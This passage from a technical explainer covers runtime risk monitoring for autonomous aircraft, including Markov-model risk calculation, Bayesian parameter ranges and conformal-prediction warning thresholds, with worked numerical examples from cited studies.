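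The same can happen with the stall monitor. In the two-state illustration, if ice on the wing changed its vibration so that a stall produced readings around 2 instead of 4, the monitor would report normal flight with high confidence. If the ice instead produced readings around 8, the problem would be easier to deal with because those readings would fall outside the envelope.

Other assumptions go unchecked because nobody included them in the model. The ACAS X proofs cover two aircraft, so a monitor derived from them would have no variable for a third. If a third aircraft arrived, one of the original two could turn towards it while both still moved as the model permits. Paul and colleagues describe a monitor for a six-rotor drone that uses the drone's rotation to detect the sudden failure of three particular rotors. They proved that the monitor's code follows its specification, but the specification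 doesn't cover failure of the other three rotors.

Combining probabilities does not solve this problem, because leaving an assumption out of the formula has the same effect as treating it as certain. In the landing example, two independent assumptions gave a combined probability of 85.5%. If the proof also needs the wing to be free of ice, and this is true on only 80% of such approaches, the figure should be about 68%, but the monitor would still output 85.5%.

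## Calculating short-term risk from a model updated in flight

When a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, the proof no longer applies, but the aircraft still has to fly through the next few seconds. Its computer can use recent measurements to calculate how dangerous they are likely to be. It works in a loop:

1. Measure the aircraft's state and surroundings, such as its position, the wind and recent message delays.
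2. Update the model's parameters, the numbers that engineers left open.
3. Compute the probability of violating a named property within the horizon, the short period that the calculation covers.
4. Report an upper bound on that probability, with the assumptions behind it.
5. Repeat.

Engineers choose the model's structure before flight, including its variables and how they affect each other, and the loop changes only the model's numerical values. Paul and colleagues describe a similar loop that updates a proof's parameters when conditions leave the proof's correctness envelope, but leave an implementation for aircraft to future work.

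For the third step, the computer can evaluate a formula, analyse a Markov model or run many simulations.

### A formula for message delays

A formula works for message delays between aircraft sharing an airspace. Because these delays have no upper limit, no calculation can give a time by which the aircraft will certainly agree to admit a newcomer. Paul and colleagues suggest using a probability instead. If agreement took at most 1 second with 99.999999999% probability, a newcomer could choose plans that start more than a second later, with a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹.

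Paul, Patterson and Varela (2021), in *Formal Guarantees of Timely Progress for Distributed Knowledge Propagation*, calculate such probabilities from a model of how aircraft relay messages. The sender gives a copy of its message to M − 1 other aircraft, so M aircraft carry it. Each carrier keeps its copy until it comes within radio range of the receiver, then delivers it instantly. If a carrier meets the receiver at an average rate of λ per second and the waiting time is exponential, the chance that it has still not delivered after t seconds is e^(−λt). The message is late only if all M carriers are still waiting. If they are independent, these chances multiply, so the delay T satisfies

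P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λMt)

For a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ at 1 second, λM must be 11 × ln 10, or about 25.3 per second. With ten carriers, each would have to meet the receiver about 2.5 times a second. If each met it once every ten minutes, the sender would need about 15,000 carriers. The formula is more realistic for messages that wait minutes for a passing aircraft. If the sender and receiver are already in range, the delay comes from their radios and computers instead.

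The example shows how sensitive a very small probability is to an error in the rate. If the true rate is 20% lower, about 20.3 per second, the failure probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, about 160 times larger. The same 20% error would raise a failure probability of 1% to only 2.5%.

An aircraft could estimate the rate by dividing the number of messages it has received by their total waiting time. It would need about 100 messages to get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, and about 5,000 to know the failure probability to within a factor of two. Even 5,000 messages would not be enough to check that the exponential distribution holds for very long delays. If a building blocked one message in a million for more than a second, the aircraft would probably see no such message among its 5,000, but the failure probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 100,000 times the calculated value.

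Once the aircraft have agreed, an aircraft sends the updated list of flight plans to each of R recipients and waits for all their replies. It then tells each recipient that all the others have the list, and waits for a second set of replies. This takes 4R messages, which in the worst case travel one at a time. With five recipients and a rate of 25.3 messages per second, the 20 messages take an average of 0.8 seconds. The chance that they take more than 1 second is about 12%, compared with 10⁻¹¹ for any single message. Allowing 1.26 seconds for all 20 reduces the chance of running over to 1%, and allowing 2.6 seconds reduces it to 10⁻¹¹.

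Recipients also need time to process the messages. Paul, Patterson and Varela model each aircraft as a queue, in which messages arrive at random and wait their turn. If a computer can process 100 messages a second and 60 arrive, the average delay is 1/(100 − 60) seconds, or 25 milliseconds. If 80 arrive, it doubles to 50. The researchers combine the two kinds of delay with the inequality

P(total ≤ x + y) ≥ P(transmission ≤ x) × P(processing ≤ y)

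At 60 arrivals a second, the aircraft process the 20 messages within 0.80 seconds with 99% probability. Including the 1.26 seconds for transmission, the whole exchange finishes within 2.06 seconds with at least 98% probability.

The multiplication is valid only if transmission delays are independent of processing delays, the delays of different messages are independent of each other, and the meeting times of every pair of aircraft follow the same exponential distribution. A storm could violate these assumptions by delaying many messages at once and making aircraft send more of them, which would lengthen the queues.

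Paul and colleagues checked their derivation in Athena, using a library of 71 axioms and 27 theorems. They assumed two standard results from queueing theory instead of proving them. The check makes an algebraic mistake unlikely, but it cannot show that real delays are independent or exponentially distributed.

### Probabilistic model checking

Few properties have such a simple formula. A Markov model is more flexible and divides a situation into states, giving the probability of moving from each state to the others in one step. These probabilities depend only on the present state.

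Suppose the landing aircraft can be on track, drifting or outside its approach corridor. Each second, an aircraft on track has a 2% chance of starting to drift. A drifting aircraft has a 60% chance of returning to its track, a 35% chance of continuing to drift and a 5% chance of leaving the corridor. The figures are illustrative.

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates how likely such a model is to reach a given state. It can work backwards from the end of the horizon, as Katz and colleagues did for collision avoidance networks. The risk from state s over the next h seconds is

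r(h, s) = Σ P(s, s′) r(h − 1, s′)

P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one second, and the sum covers every possible next state. The risk is always 1 for an aircraft outside the corridor. For all other states, the risk is 0 when no time remains.

| Horizon | Risk if on track | Risk if drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 seconds | 0.23% | 7.4% |
| 10 seconds | 1.3% | 8.6% |

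Running a model checker throughout a flight takes time and battery power. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, suggest solving the model before the mission with the parameters left as unknowns. Let a be the chance of starting to drift, b the chance that a drifting aircraft leaves the corridor and c the chance that it continues to drift. The risk over three seconds for an aircraft on track is then

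ab(2 − a + c)

In flight, the computer only has to insert the current values into the formula. If gusts raise b from 5% to 8%, the risk rises from 0.23% to 0.37%. Engineers can also see from the formula that the risk increases with all three parameters, so inserting the highest plausible value of each gives an upper bound on the risk. Zhao and colleagues note that modern tools can derive such formulas for models with thousands of states.

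### Repeated simulation

A computer can also simulate the next few seconds many times, with random gusts and sensor errors, and count the violations. Suppose the model's true probability of a violation is p, and a share p̂ of n independent simulations contain one. Hoeffding's inequality, whose one-sided form gave the bound for perception contracts, limits the chance that these differ by ε or more:

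Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which requires

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445 simulations

The number of simulations needed does not depend on how many variables the model has, so simulation avoids the very large grids that make other methods impractical. Each simulation still takes longer if the model is more detailed.

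A margin of one percentage point is adequate for estimating a risk of 5%, but not a risk of 1 in 10,000. If none of the 18,445 simulations contains a violation, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper bound of about 0.016%. Importance sampling can help with rarer events.

Recalculating the bound also creates more chances for it to be wrong. Over a 40-second approach with a new 95% bound every second, up to two of the 40 bounds could be wrong on average. For 95% confidence that all 40 are correct, each bound would need 99.875% confidence, which takes about 36,900 simulations a second.

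The inequality covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations, not errors in the simulator.

### Allowing for uncertain parameters

An aircraft has to estimate its model's parameters from limited data. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) warns that a single estimate always contains some error, which the risk calculation can amplify. The paper instead calculates a range of values using Bayesian updating, which combines earlier knowledge with new observations.

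For an event that happens regularly, the basic estimate of its rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here n is the number of events observed in time t, and λ₀ is the engineers' earlier estimate, which they give the same weight as t₀ seconds of observation. In the message example, suppose they expected a rate of 25.3 per second and gave this the weight of 4 seconds of data. In flight, 200 messages arrive over a total waiting time of 10 seconds, a rate of 20 per second, so the updated estimate is 21.5 per second.

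Experts often disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so Zhao and colleagues allow a range for each. If λ₀ is between 22 and 28 per second and t₀ is between 2 and 8 seconds, the updated rate is between 20.3 and 23.6 per second. The chance that a message takes more than 1 second is then between 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The upper probability is about 25 times the lower one, although the rates differ by only 16%.

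The updated range is also wider when the observed rate falls outside the experts' range. If the observed rate had been 25, inside the experts' range, the updated range would have been narrower, from 23.7 to 26.3. Zhao and colleagues recommend using conflicts between expected and observed rates to detect dangerous situations.

Catastrophic failures need a different method, because engineers normally have no examples and would redesign the system if one occurred. Zhao and colleagues require only partial knowledge, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours, and calculate bounds that hold for every distribution consistent with it. As failure-free hours accumulate, a simplified version of the upper bound falls, but it levels off at 10⁻⁶/0.9, or about 1.1 per million hours. This happens because one of the permitted distributions puts nearly all its probability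 at one per million hours, and failure-free operation cannot change an initial belief that certain.

The ranges can then go into an interval Markov model, which gives a lower and upper limit for the probability of each transition. Suppose a drifting aircraft has between a 3% and an 8% chance of leaving the corridor each second, and its chance of returning to its track falls as the chance of leaving rises. Its risk of leaving the corridor within 10 seconds is then between 5.2% and 13.8%. A computer designed to report the worst case would give 13.8%.

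Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. The vehicle had six chains to visit, and its plan had to keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and the expected energy use within the remaining battery charge. Among the plans that met both limits, the vehicle chose one that cleaned the most chains.

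At the third chain, the vehicle compared eight plans that included cleaning it, all of which met the limits. The first attempt failed, using energy and lowering the vehicle's estimate of how reliably it could clean the chain, so only seven plans remained acceptable. After a second failure, five remained. The vehicle chose a less ambitious plan for the later chains and succeeded on its third attempt. The simulation shows that the loop can change a decision during a mission, but it does not test whether the 5% limit was accurate.

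### When the state is also uncertain

Even with exact parameters, an aircraft may not know which state it is in. If camera readings give a 70% chance that it is on track and a 30% chance that it is drifting, its 10-second risk is

0.7 × 1.3% + 0.3 × 8.6% ≈ 3.5%

A hidden Markov model makes this calculation possible by separating the true state from the noisy observations. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden Markov models with intervals for the transition probabilities. The method starts with intervals from almost 0 to almost 1 and narrows them using simulated runs. Where the calculated risk is still very uncertain, it collects more runs from similar situations. It fixes the intervals before operation, so only the estimate of the current state changes in flight.

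In one test by Skurka and colleagues, an aeroplane approaches a runway while vehicles move across it. The model contains the distance to the runway and the true and observed positions of the vehicles. Its smallest version has 1,170 states, and the interval monitor estimates the risk 25 steps ahead. They compared this monitor with an ideal one, which uses the exact model but receives the same noisy observations. The interval monitor slightly overestimated the risk, so it had a lower miss rate at every warning threshold, and its false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

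In a test with two robots, a model that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while a model that used intervals almost never did. This supports using intervals, although all the tests were in simulation.

The methods were less successful on the larger airport models. With 10,760 states, every method gave results far from the ideal, perhaps because collisions were too rare in the simulated runs. The experiments on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

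### Approving a range of conditions

Engineers can also use uncertain parameters to decide where an aircraft may fly. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that authorities first approve a system for limited uses and extend the approval as evidence accumulates, a process it compares to the staged testing of drugs. Developers begin with models and laboratory tests, then look for failures in supervised trials, and finally monitor the system in approved conditions. They can return to an earlier stage if the results contradict the model.

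In the paper's example, a drone delivers a package in an area where a delivery robot moves at random. The drone loses its connection with probability p₁ and must land where it is. It reconnects with probability p₂. An incident occurs if the drone lands in the same place as the robot. The model is a Markov decision process, a Markov model in which the drone can also choose actions.

Bakirtzis and colleagues sample values of p₁ and p₂. Each pair gives an ordinary decision process, for which the model checker Storm finds the best strategy and its probability of success. If the two probabilities are equal, the drone delivers the package without incident at least about 93% of the time. If trials show that the probabilities differ, developers have to repeat the calculation for both parameters separately. A finite sample could miss a combination with a lower success rate, unless engineers can show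 that the results change smoothly between the sampled values.

An authority might use the results to approve flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb could meet this limit, but a city with concrete buildings might need extra signal towers or a better radio on the drone. If the drone can land on rooftops, it can avoid the robot whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but it may have to wait there for a long time, so developers would need to add the battery charge to the model.

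Bakirtzis and colleagues make these calculations during design and testing, but a drone could check the limit in flight. If the model's steps were independent, 19 in a row without a lost connection would give 95% confidence that p₁ is below 0.15. But in a city, losses are likely to cluster behind buildings, so 19 steps without a loss in an open square would be weak evidence about the next street.

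### What a local calculation gains and misses

A local guarantee needs a much smaller model than a guarantee for a whole flight. A computer that checks only whether the landing aircraft will stay in its corridor can leave out the engine temperature and traffic 20 kilometres away. It can use the current wind at the runway instead of an average over all approved conditions. Less can also happen in a short time, so other traffic can reach only a small region.

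A short horizon can hide a danger that develops slowly. If a drone flying into a narrowing valley calculates its risk over the next 10 seconds, the result may stay low until the drone no longer has room to turn around. Engineers can reduce this problem by requiring a safe way out at the end of every horizon, as with the "safeable" advisories of ACAS X, but they then have to include the escape manoeuvre in the calculation.

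A risk limit that seems strict for one calculation may be far too loose for a whole flight, because small risks accumulate. If an aircraft faces a 0.1% risk in every 10-second period, and the periods are independent, its risk over a 30-minute flight is about 16%.

Updating the parameters does not correct a model with the wrong structure. In the landing example, an aircraft that has drifted for several seconds may be more likely to leave the corridor than one that has just started to drift. The model has a single state for both, so even with unlimited data its 5% estimate would be an average that is too low for the aircraft that has drifted longer. Engineers could add a state for prolonged drifting, but only if they recognised the problem.

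Skurka and colleagues tested a similar error by withholding some variables from the learning program. Their guarantee that the intervals eventually converge to the true probabilities no longer applied. In a test based on snakes and ladders, the resulting monitor significantly underestimated some risks.

Data from the current flight can also go out of date. Suppose the message rate suddenly falls from 25.3 to 15 per second, and the computer averages equal amounts of data from before and after the change. It calculates a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 1 second, but the true value is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging over a shorter period makes the estimate respond sooner but also makes it noisier. Zhao and colleagues suggest using statistical tests to detect such changes and then recalibrating the estimate.

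### Computing time on board

A risk calculation has to finish while the aircraft can still act on the result. If a computer takes 2 seconds to calculate the risk over the next 10 seconds, only 8 of those seconds remain when the result arrives. If going around takes 5 seconds, the aircraft has 3 seconds to spare. At 30 metres per second, it will also have moved 60 metres since the measurements, so the calculation should start from the position predicted for the moment the result arrives.

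Evaluating a prepared formula takes almost no time, but if each simulation run takes a millisecond, 18,445 runs take more than 18 seconds on one processor. Accepting a margin of error of two percentage points instead of one reduces this to 4.6 seconds, and the computer can also divide the runs among several processors.

For Markov models, the computation time depends on the size of the model and on how the computer handles uncertainty. Skurka and colleagues compared four monitors for the two-robot problem, using a model with 2,161 states, 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps.

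| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a system model | 10 seconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 seconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Markov model with single probabilities | 9 seconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Markov model with intervals | 110 seconds | 20 milliseconds |

The interval model was about 11 times slower than the one with single probabilities. These times come from a server using 16 processor cores, and the researchers had not tried to optimise their program. On a flight computer 20 times slower, the interval calculation would take 0.4 seconds, fast enough to update once a second. A larger model or a longer series of observations would take more time.

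Comparing possible actions multiplies the computation. With six chains, the underwater vehicle had 64 possible plans, and each additional chain would double that number. Zhao and colleagues found that model checking took almost all the computing time and updating the parameters took very little. A slow-moving underwater vehicle can wait for the result, but an aircraft on final approach would have to limit the number of plans in advance.

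Engineers cannot rely only on the average calculation time for a safety function, because the calculation may take longest in an unusual situation, when the result matters most. They therefore have to set a deadline and decide what the aircraft will do if the calculation misses it. Reusing the previous result is risky if conditions are changing quickly. A more cautious design treats a missing result as a warning.

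## Setting warning thresholds from simulated or recorded flights

A risk calculated from a model can be wrong if the model omits something important. If engineers have enough past cases, they can instead record how far off the prediction was in each one and set a threshold from those errors. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution, whereas the stall monitor needed its readings to follow bell curves and the formula for message delays needed an exponential distribution. It uses only the ranking of the past errors by size.

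### A bound from ranks

Suppose a landing aircraft's computer predicts how far from the centreline the wheels will touch down, and engineers know the prediction error on nine earlier approaches. If nothing distinguishes the new approach from the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. The largest of the nine earlier errors is therefore an upper bound on the new one with 90% probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

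In general, engineers choose a score that reduces each case to one number, such as the size of the error. They sort the N past scores and call the kth smallest s(k). The new score can exceed s(k) only if it takes one of the top N + 1 − k places among all N + 1 scores, so

Pr(new score ≤ s(k)) ≥ k / (N + 1)

To make this probability at least 1 − ε, they choose

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past approaches and an ε of 5%, k is 95, so the 95th smallest error is the threshold. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, adds that the probability is at most 1/(N + 1) above the target if the scores vary continuously. The threshold is therefore not much higher than it needs to be for the chosen score.

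The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the past cases and the new case were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent flights in the same conditions satisfy it, but a new camera or a change of season could break it. Successive measurements from one flight usually do not satisfy it, because a position error of 3 metres is likely to be followed by another of about 3 metres. Engineers therefore have to count each flight as one case, so a landing approach that produces 400 images adds only one to N.

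The predictor must also treat the past and new cases alike. If engineers train it on the same nine approaches, its errors on them will probably be smaller than its error on a new one. In split conformal prediction, they avoid this by training the predictor on one set of flights and ranking its errors on another, called the calibration set. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes, but engineers may have to retrain the predictor for every possible value of the quantity it predicts.

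### A warning for test pilots

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft behaves, so they have to fly it before its characteristics are fully known. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns the pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The paper's example is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

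Engineers prepare the monitor before flight, in five steps:

1. They simulate the manoeuvre repeatedly, drawing the aircraft's parameters at random from a known range each time, until they have 50 unsafe runs.
2. From each unsafe run, they take the measurements available 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the limit.
3. They fit a linear formula to the safe runs that predicts the aircraft's measurements 0.25 seconds ahead.
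4. They give each unsafe case a score that compares its prediction with those from the other runs.
5. They rank the 50 scores and choose a threshold.

The measurements are the sideslip angle, the roll and yaw rates, the sideways acceleration and the positions of the rudder and ailerons. The formula uses the latest three sets of these six values, taken 0.05 seconds apart, so it turns 18 numbers into a prediction of six. The score of a predicted state is

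(squared distance to the nearest unsafe case) − (squared distance to the nearest safe case)

A state at a squared distance of 0.2 from an unsafe case and 0.9 from a safe one has a score of −0.7, so low scores indicate danger. The miss rate is the share of truly unsafe cases in which the monitor gives no timely warning. For a target miss rate of 10%, k is ⌈51 × 0.9⌉, or 46, and the monitor warns whenever the score is at or below the 46th smallest of the 50 unsafe cases' scores. This threshold would have missed the other four unsafe cases, which had higher scores.

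Feldman and colleagues use the same 50 unsafe cases to calculate distances and to set the threshold, which makes the method a form of full conformal prediction. They score each past unsafe case by its distance to the nearest of the other 49. A strict ranking would also include the new case among the possible neighbours, which could shorten these distances but never lengthen them. Leaving the new case out therefore gives a threshold that is the same or higher, so the monitor warns at least as often as it needs to.

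The limit on the miss rate holds even if the score is useless. A monitor that drew its scores at random would also miss at most 10% of unsafe cases, but only because it would warn at about nine in ten checks. A good score reduces false alarms, which the theorem does not limit.

To test the method, Feldman and colleagues prepared monitors from ten different datasets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tried them on 500 further runs. The average miss rate stayed below the target, and most safe runs passed without a warning over a wide range of targets. They also tried four other scores:

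- The first applied the nearest-neighbour comparison directly to the 18 measurements, without predicting ahead.
- The second used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to compress the 18 measurements into six numbers.
- The third used only the present sideways acceleration.
- The fourth used only the predicted sideways acceleration.

The nearest-neighbour monitor gave fewer false alarms than the first three but more than the fourth, which had the advantage of using the engineers' knowledge that the limit concerns sideways acceleration. Feldman and colleagues designed the nearest-neighbour score for limits that are harder to express, such as one that requires a long calculation of structural loads or depends on a pilot's judgement. The experiment did not test the score on such a limit. Predicting ahead did help, since the predicted acceleration worked better than the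 present one.

The monitor can also display a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the aircraft's predicted state becomes more like past unsafe cases. A reading of 0.8 means that about four fifths of those cases looked less dangerous than the present state, not that the aircraft has an 80% chance of exceeding the limit. In the unsafe run that Feldman and colleagues show, the number peaked about 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the limit, while in the safe run it stayed at its minimum.

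All these results come from a simulation with linear equations and a fixed sequence of rudder commands, and nobody flew the monitor on an aircraft. The test runs came from the same simulator and range of parameters as the unsafe cases, so they were exchangeable by design. A warning of 0.25 seconds leaves a pilot little time to notice it and move the controls, although an automatic recovery function could respond faster.

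### What fifty unsafe cases can support

A target of 1% shows the limits of a small dataset. With 50 unsafe cases, k is ⌈51 × 0.99⌉, or 51, but there is no 51st score. The only threshold that satisfies the theorem is infinite, so the monitor would have to warn all the time. To obtain a finite threshold, engineers need

N ≥ (1 − ε) / ε

Fifty unsafe cases can support a miss rate no lower than 1 in 51, or about 2%. A miss rate of 5% needs 19 unsafe cases, 1% needs 99, and one in a billion needs 999,999,999. If one simulated run in 20 were unsafe, engineers would have to simulate about 20 billion runs to collect that many unsafe cases.

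A miss rate is a share of unsafe cases, so engineers cannot compare it directly with a target per flight hour. If 1 manoeuvre in 1,000 would become unsafe and the monitor misses 2% of those, then 1 manoeuvre in 50,000 becomes unsafe without a timely warning.

The theorem's probability also averages over the random choice of past cases. Engineers normally collect one calibration set and use it for many flights, and an unlucky set can produce a poor threshold for all of them. The coverage of a threshold is the share of new cases that it bounds, which for a warning monitor is one minus the miss rate. In split conformal prediction with independent cases and continuous scores, the coverage follows a beta distribution, which describes a random number between 0 and 1:

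coverage ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k)

Coverage varies between calibration sets, with the same distribution as the kth smallest of N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For 50 cases and a target of 90%, its mean is 46/51, or 0.90, and its standard deviation is 0.04. About 43% of calibration sets would give a coverage below 90%, and 1 in 20 would give less than about 83%, which means a miss rate above about 17% instead of the intended 10%.

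The formula does not apply exactly to the nearest-neighbour monitor, which has no separate calibration set, but it does apply to the score based on predicted acceleration, since that score makes no comparison with the unsafe cases. Feldman and colleagues found that the miss rate of that monitor was slightly above the target, and attributed this to averaging over a limited number of datasets. The formula supports their explanation, because the average of ten coverages, each with a standard deviation of 0.04, has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so an excess of one percentage point would not be surprising.

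### A stronger promise for small datasets

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for the particular threshold engineers will use. They work on fast approximations of slow engineering simulations, where even a large dataset may contain few examples from one region of an aircraft's surface. In their example with 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, about 46% of thresholds have true coverage below the target, and about 10% have true coverage below 86%.

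Under their proposal, engineers choose a minimum coverage C_min and a confidence 1 − α, and require

Pr(coverage ≥ C_min) ≥ 1 − α

They then use the beta distribution to find the lowest rank that meets this requirement. For 50 cases and a required coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the 48th smallest score is too low because its coverage would fall below 90% for about 11% of calibration sets. The 49th smallest score's coverage would fall below 90% for only 3.4% of sets, so engineers would use it. The table gives the ranks for other numbers of cases.

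| Past cases | Rank for an average coverage of 90% | Standard deviation of that coverage | Rank for at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 6.3 percentage points | None |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 percentage points | 49 |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 percentage points | 96 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 percentage points | 916 |

With 1,000 cases, the two ranks are close, and they continue to converge as the dataset grows. With 20 cases, even the largest past score is too low for this guarantee, which requires at least 29 cases, compared with nine for the ordinary one. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes another way to obtain the same kind of guarantee, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to raise the rank. This method is simpler to calculate but needs at least 170 cases for these targets.

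A higher rank means a higher threshold, so a warning monitor gives more false alarms and a position prediction has a wider margin of error. Setting the threshold at the 49th-ranked score from 50 cases gives an average miss rate of about 4%, although engineers asked only for a maximum of 10%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting lower minimum coverage or lower confidence if the results are too cautious to be useful.

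Under the stronger guarantee, engineers can only claim a higher miss rate from the same data. The largest of 50 past scores has a coverage of at least 94.2% with 95% confidence, so the lowest miss rate they can claim is 5.8%, not 2%. This again approximately follows the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, which gives 3/50, or 6%. Claiming a miss rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion unsafe cases.

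### From one moment to a whole flight

A bound for one moment gives little assurance about a whole manoeuvre. Suppose a computer predicts another aircraft's position at each of the next 20 time steps and draws a circle around each prediction that contains the true position with 95% probability. The chance that all 20 circles contain the aircraft is 36% if misses at different time steps are independent, but without that assumption it could be anything from 0 to 95%.

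Engineers can cover all these possibilities by dividing the permitted failure probability among the steps. If each of the 20 circles has a failure probability of at most 0.25%, the probability that any of them fails is at most 5%, regardless of how errors at different steps are related. However, each circle then needs at least 399 past flights instead of 19. The circles are also larger than necessary if flights with a large error at one step tend to have another at the next, because adding the probabilities counts the same flight several times.

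A better method gives each flight a single score, its largest error at any step. If the 95% threshold for this score is 30 metres, there is a 95% probability that every error in the new flight is at most 30 metres. Engineers rank the flights only once, so 19 past flights are enough. But predictions are usually much less accurate for the last step than for the first, so the last step would determine the threshold for both. Engineers therefore divide the error at each step by a typical large error for that step, which they take from separate data. Suppose these large errors are 2 metres after one second and 30 metres after ten, and the threshold for the scaled score is 0.8. The bounds are then 1.6 metres after one second and 24 metres after ten.

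In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians, with 20 predictions covering 2.5 seconds. They used 596 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, and repeated the experiment 500 times. When they divided the failure probability among the steps, the circles contained the whole path 99.4% of the time. With the single score, the circles were smaller and contained the whole path 94.6% of the time, close to the target.

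### Properties in temporal logic

Many properties concern the order and duration of events, so a bound on position alone is not enough. Signal temporal logic gives each trajectory a margin, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For "the height stays above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds", the margin is the lowest height in that period minus 750 metres. If a trajectory must satisfy two properties, its margin is the smaller of the two margins.

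Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, used this margin to monitor a simulated F-16 fighter during a manoeuvre that avoids the ground. They trained a neural network on 1,520 trajectories to predict the aircraft's height at each of the next 200 steps, which together last 2 seconds. For each of another 5,680 trajectories, they calculated the score

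predicted margin − actual margin

which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. For a target of 95%, the threshold C is the 5,397th smallest score. Suppose C is 40 metres, and the network predicts that the aircraft will stay at least 60 metres above the limit. The actual margin is then at least 20 metres, unless this is one of the flights, at most 5% on average, in which the prediction is too optimistic by more than 40 metres.

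In 96 of 100 test flights, the prediction overestimated the margin by no more than C. Every flight with a predicted margin above C stayed above 750 metres.

The same paper also tests an indirect method, which bounds the error in height at each step and then calculates the smallest margin that these bounds allow. It divides the allowed 5% failure probability among 200 steps, leaving 0.025% for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. The resulting margins were more cautious than those of the direct method, but the indirect method lets an engineer see which part of a property is in danger and when, which could help an aircraft choose a response. The network predicts the trajectory itself, so when the property changes, engineers only need to recalculate the threshold under either method, without retraining the network.

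In a second experiment, on self-driving cars, Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method because the simulator runs no faster than real time and they had only 200 calibration trajectories for each of two controllers. One property required the car to stay near the centre of its lane after the first 10 seconds. Another required a car that strayed too far to return within 5 seconds and stay close to the centre for 5 more. With one controller, one of the 100 test cars violated the first property even though its predicted margin was above C.

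The theorem allows such cases, and they may make up more than 5% of the cars or aircraft that appear safe, because it limits only the share of all flights that have a predicted margin above C and then violate the property. If 20% of flights have a predicted margin above C, and 5% of all flights have such a margin and then violate the property, a quarter of the flights that appeared safe are unsafe. The paper notes that its probabilities are unconditional, meaning they do not depend on what the aircraft has observed so far. An operator who wants to know the risk for flights that pass the check has to measure it separately.

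In another F-16 test in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, the aircraft had to stay above 100 feet and keep its speed to at most 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. With 700 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, the direct method's bound held in 93.4% of 500 trials, a difference that chance alone could produce. The indirect method, this time with a single scaled score for the whole trajectory, was again more cautious than necessary.

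In both F-16 tests, the calibration and test flights came from the same simulator. The survey identifies differences between simulators and real conditions as a major challenge for the method, along with assembling a good calibration set from a large but disorganised archive.

### When the average hides a rare condition

Like a probability that is calibrated only on average, a threshold with the right overall coverage can be too low in strong gusts. In the earlier mixture, where 1% of approaches are gusty, suppose a 3-metre bound on the camera's position error holds in 95.5% of the steady approaches but only 45% of the gusty ones. Its overall coverage is

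0.99 × 95.5% + 0.01 × 45% ≈ 95%

so it meets a target of 95%. The bound could even fail on every gusty approach and still meet the target if it held on 96% of the others. More calibration flights would not correct this, because they would contain the same mixture.

Ideally, the bound would hold with 95% probability at every wind speed. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues reports that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible conditions. Wind speed varies continuously, so past flights will almost never include one at exactly the current wind speed. Engineers therefore have to assume something about how errors at nearby wind speeds are related.

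The flight-test monitor is an extreme example. In its simulation, the aircraft's parameters and the pilot's commands completely determine the motion, so a particular aircraft that becomes unsafe during the manoeuvre will either get a timely warning every time it flies the manoeuvre or never get one. The 10% miss rate reflects the engineers' uncertainty about which aircraft they have, within the range they considered.

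A partial remedy is to make the bound depend on the conditions. Engineers can train a second predictor to estimate how large the error is likely to be, then divide each actual error by this estimate before ranking. If the second predictor predicts errors of 1 metre in steady wind and 4 metres in gusts, and the threshold for the scaled error is 2, the bounds are 2 metres and 8 metres. The average guarantee holds even if the second predictor is poor, but coverage in gusts improves only if its estimates reflect how gusts affect the camera.

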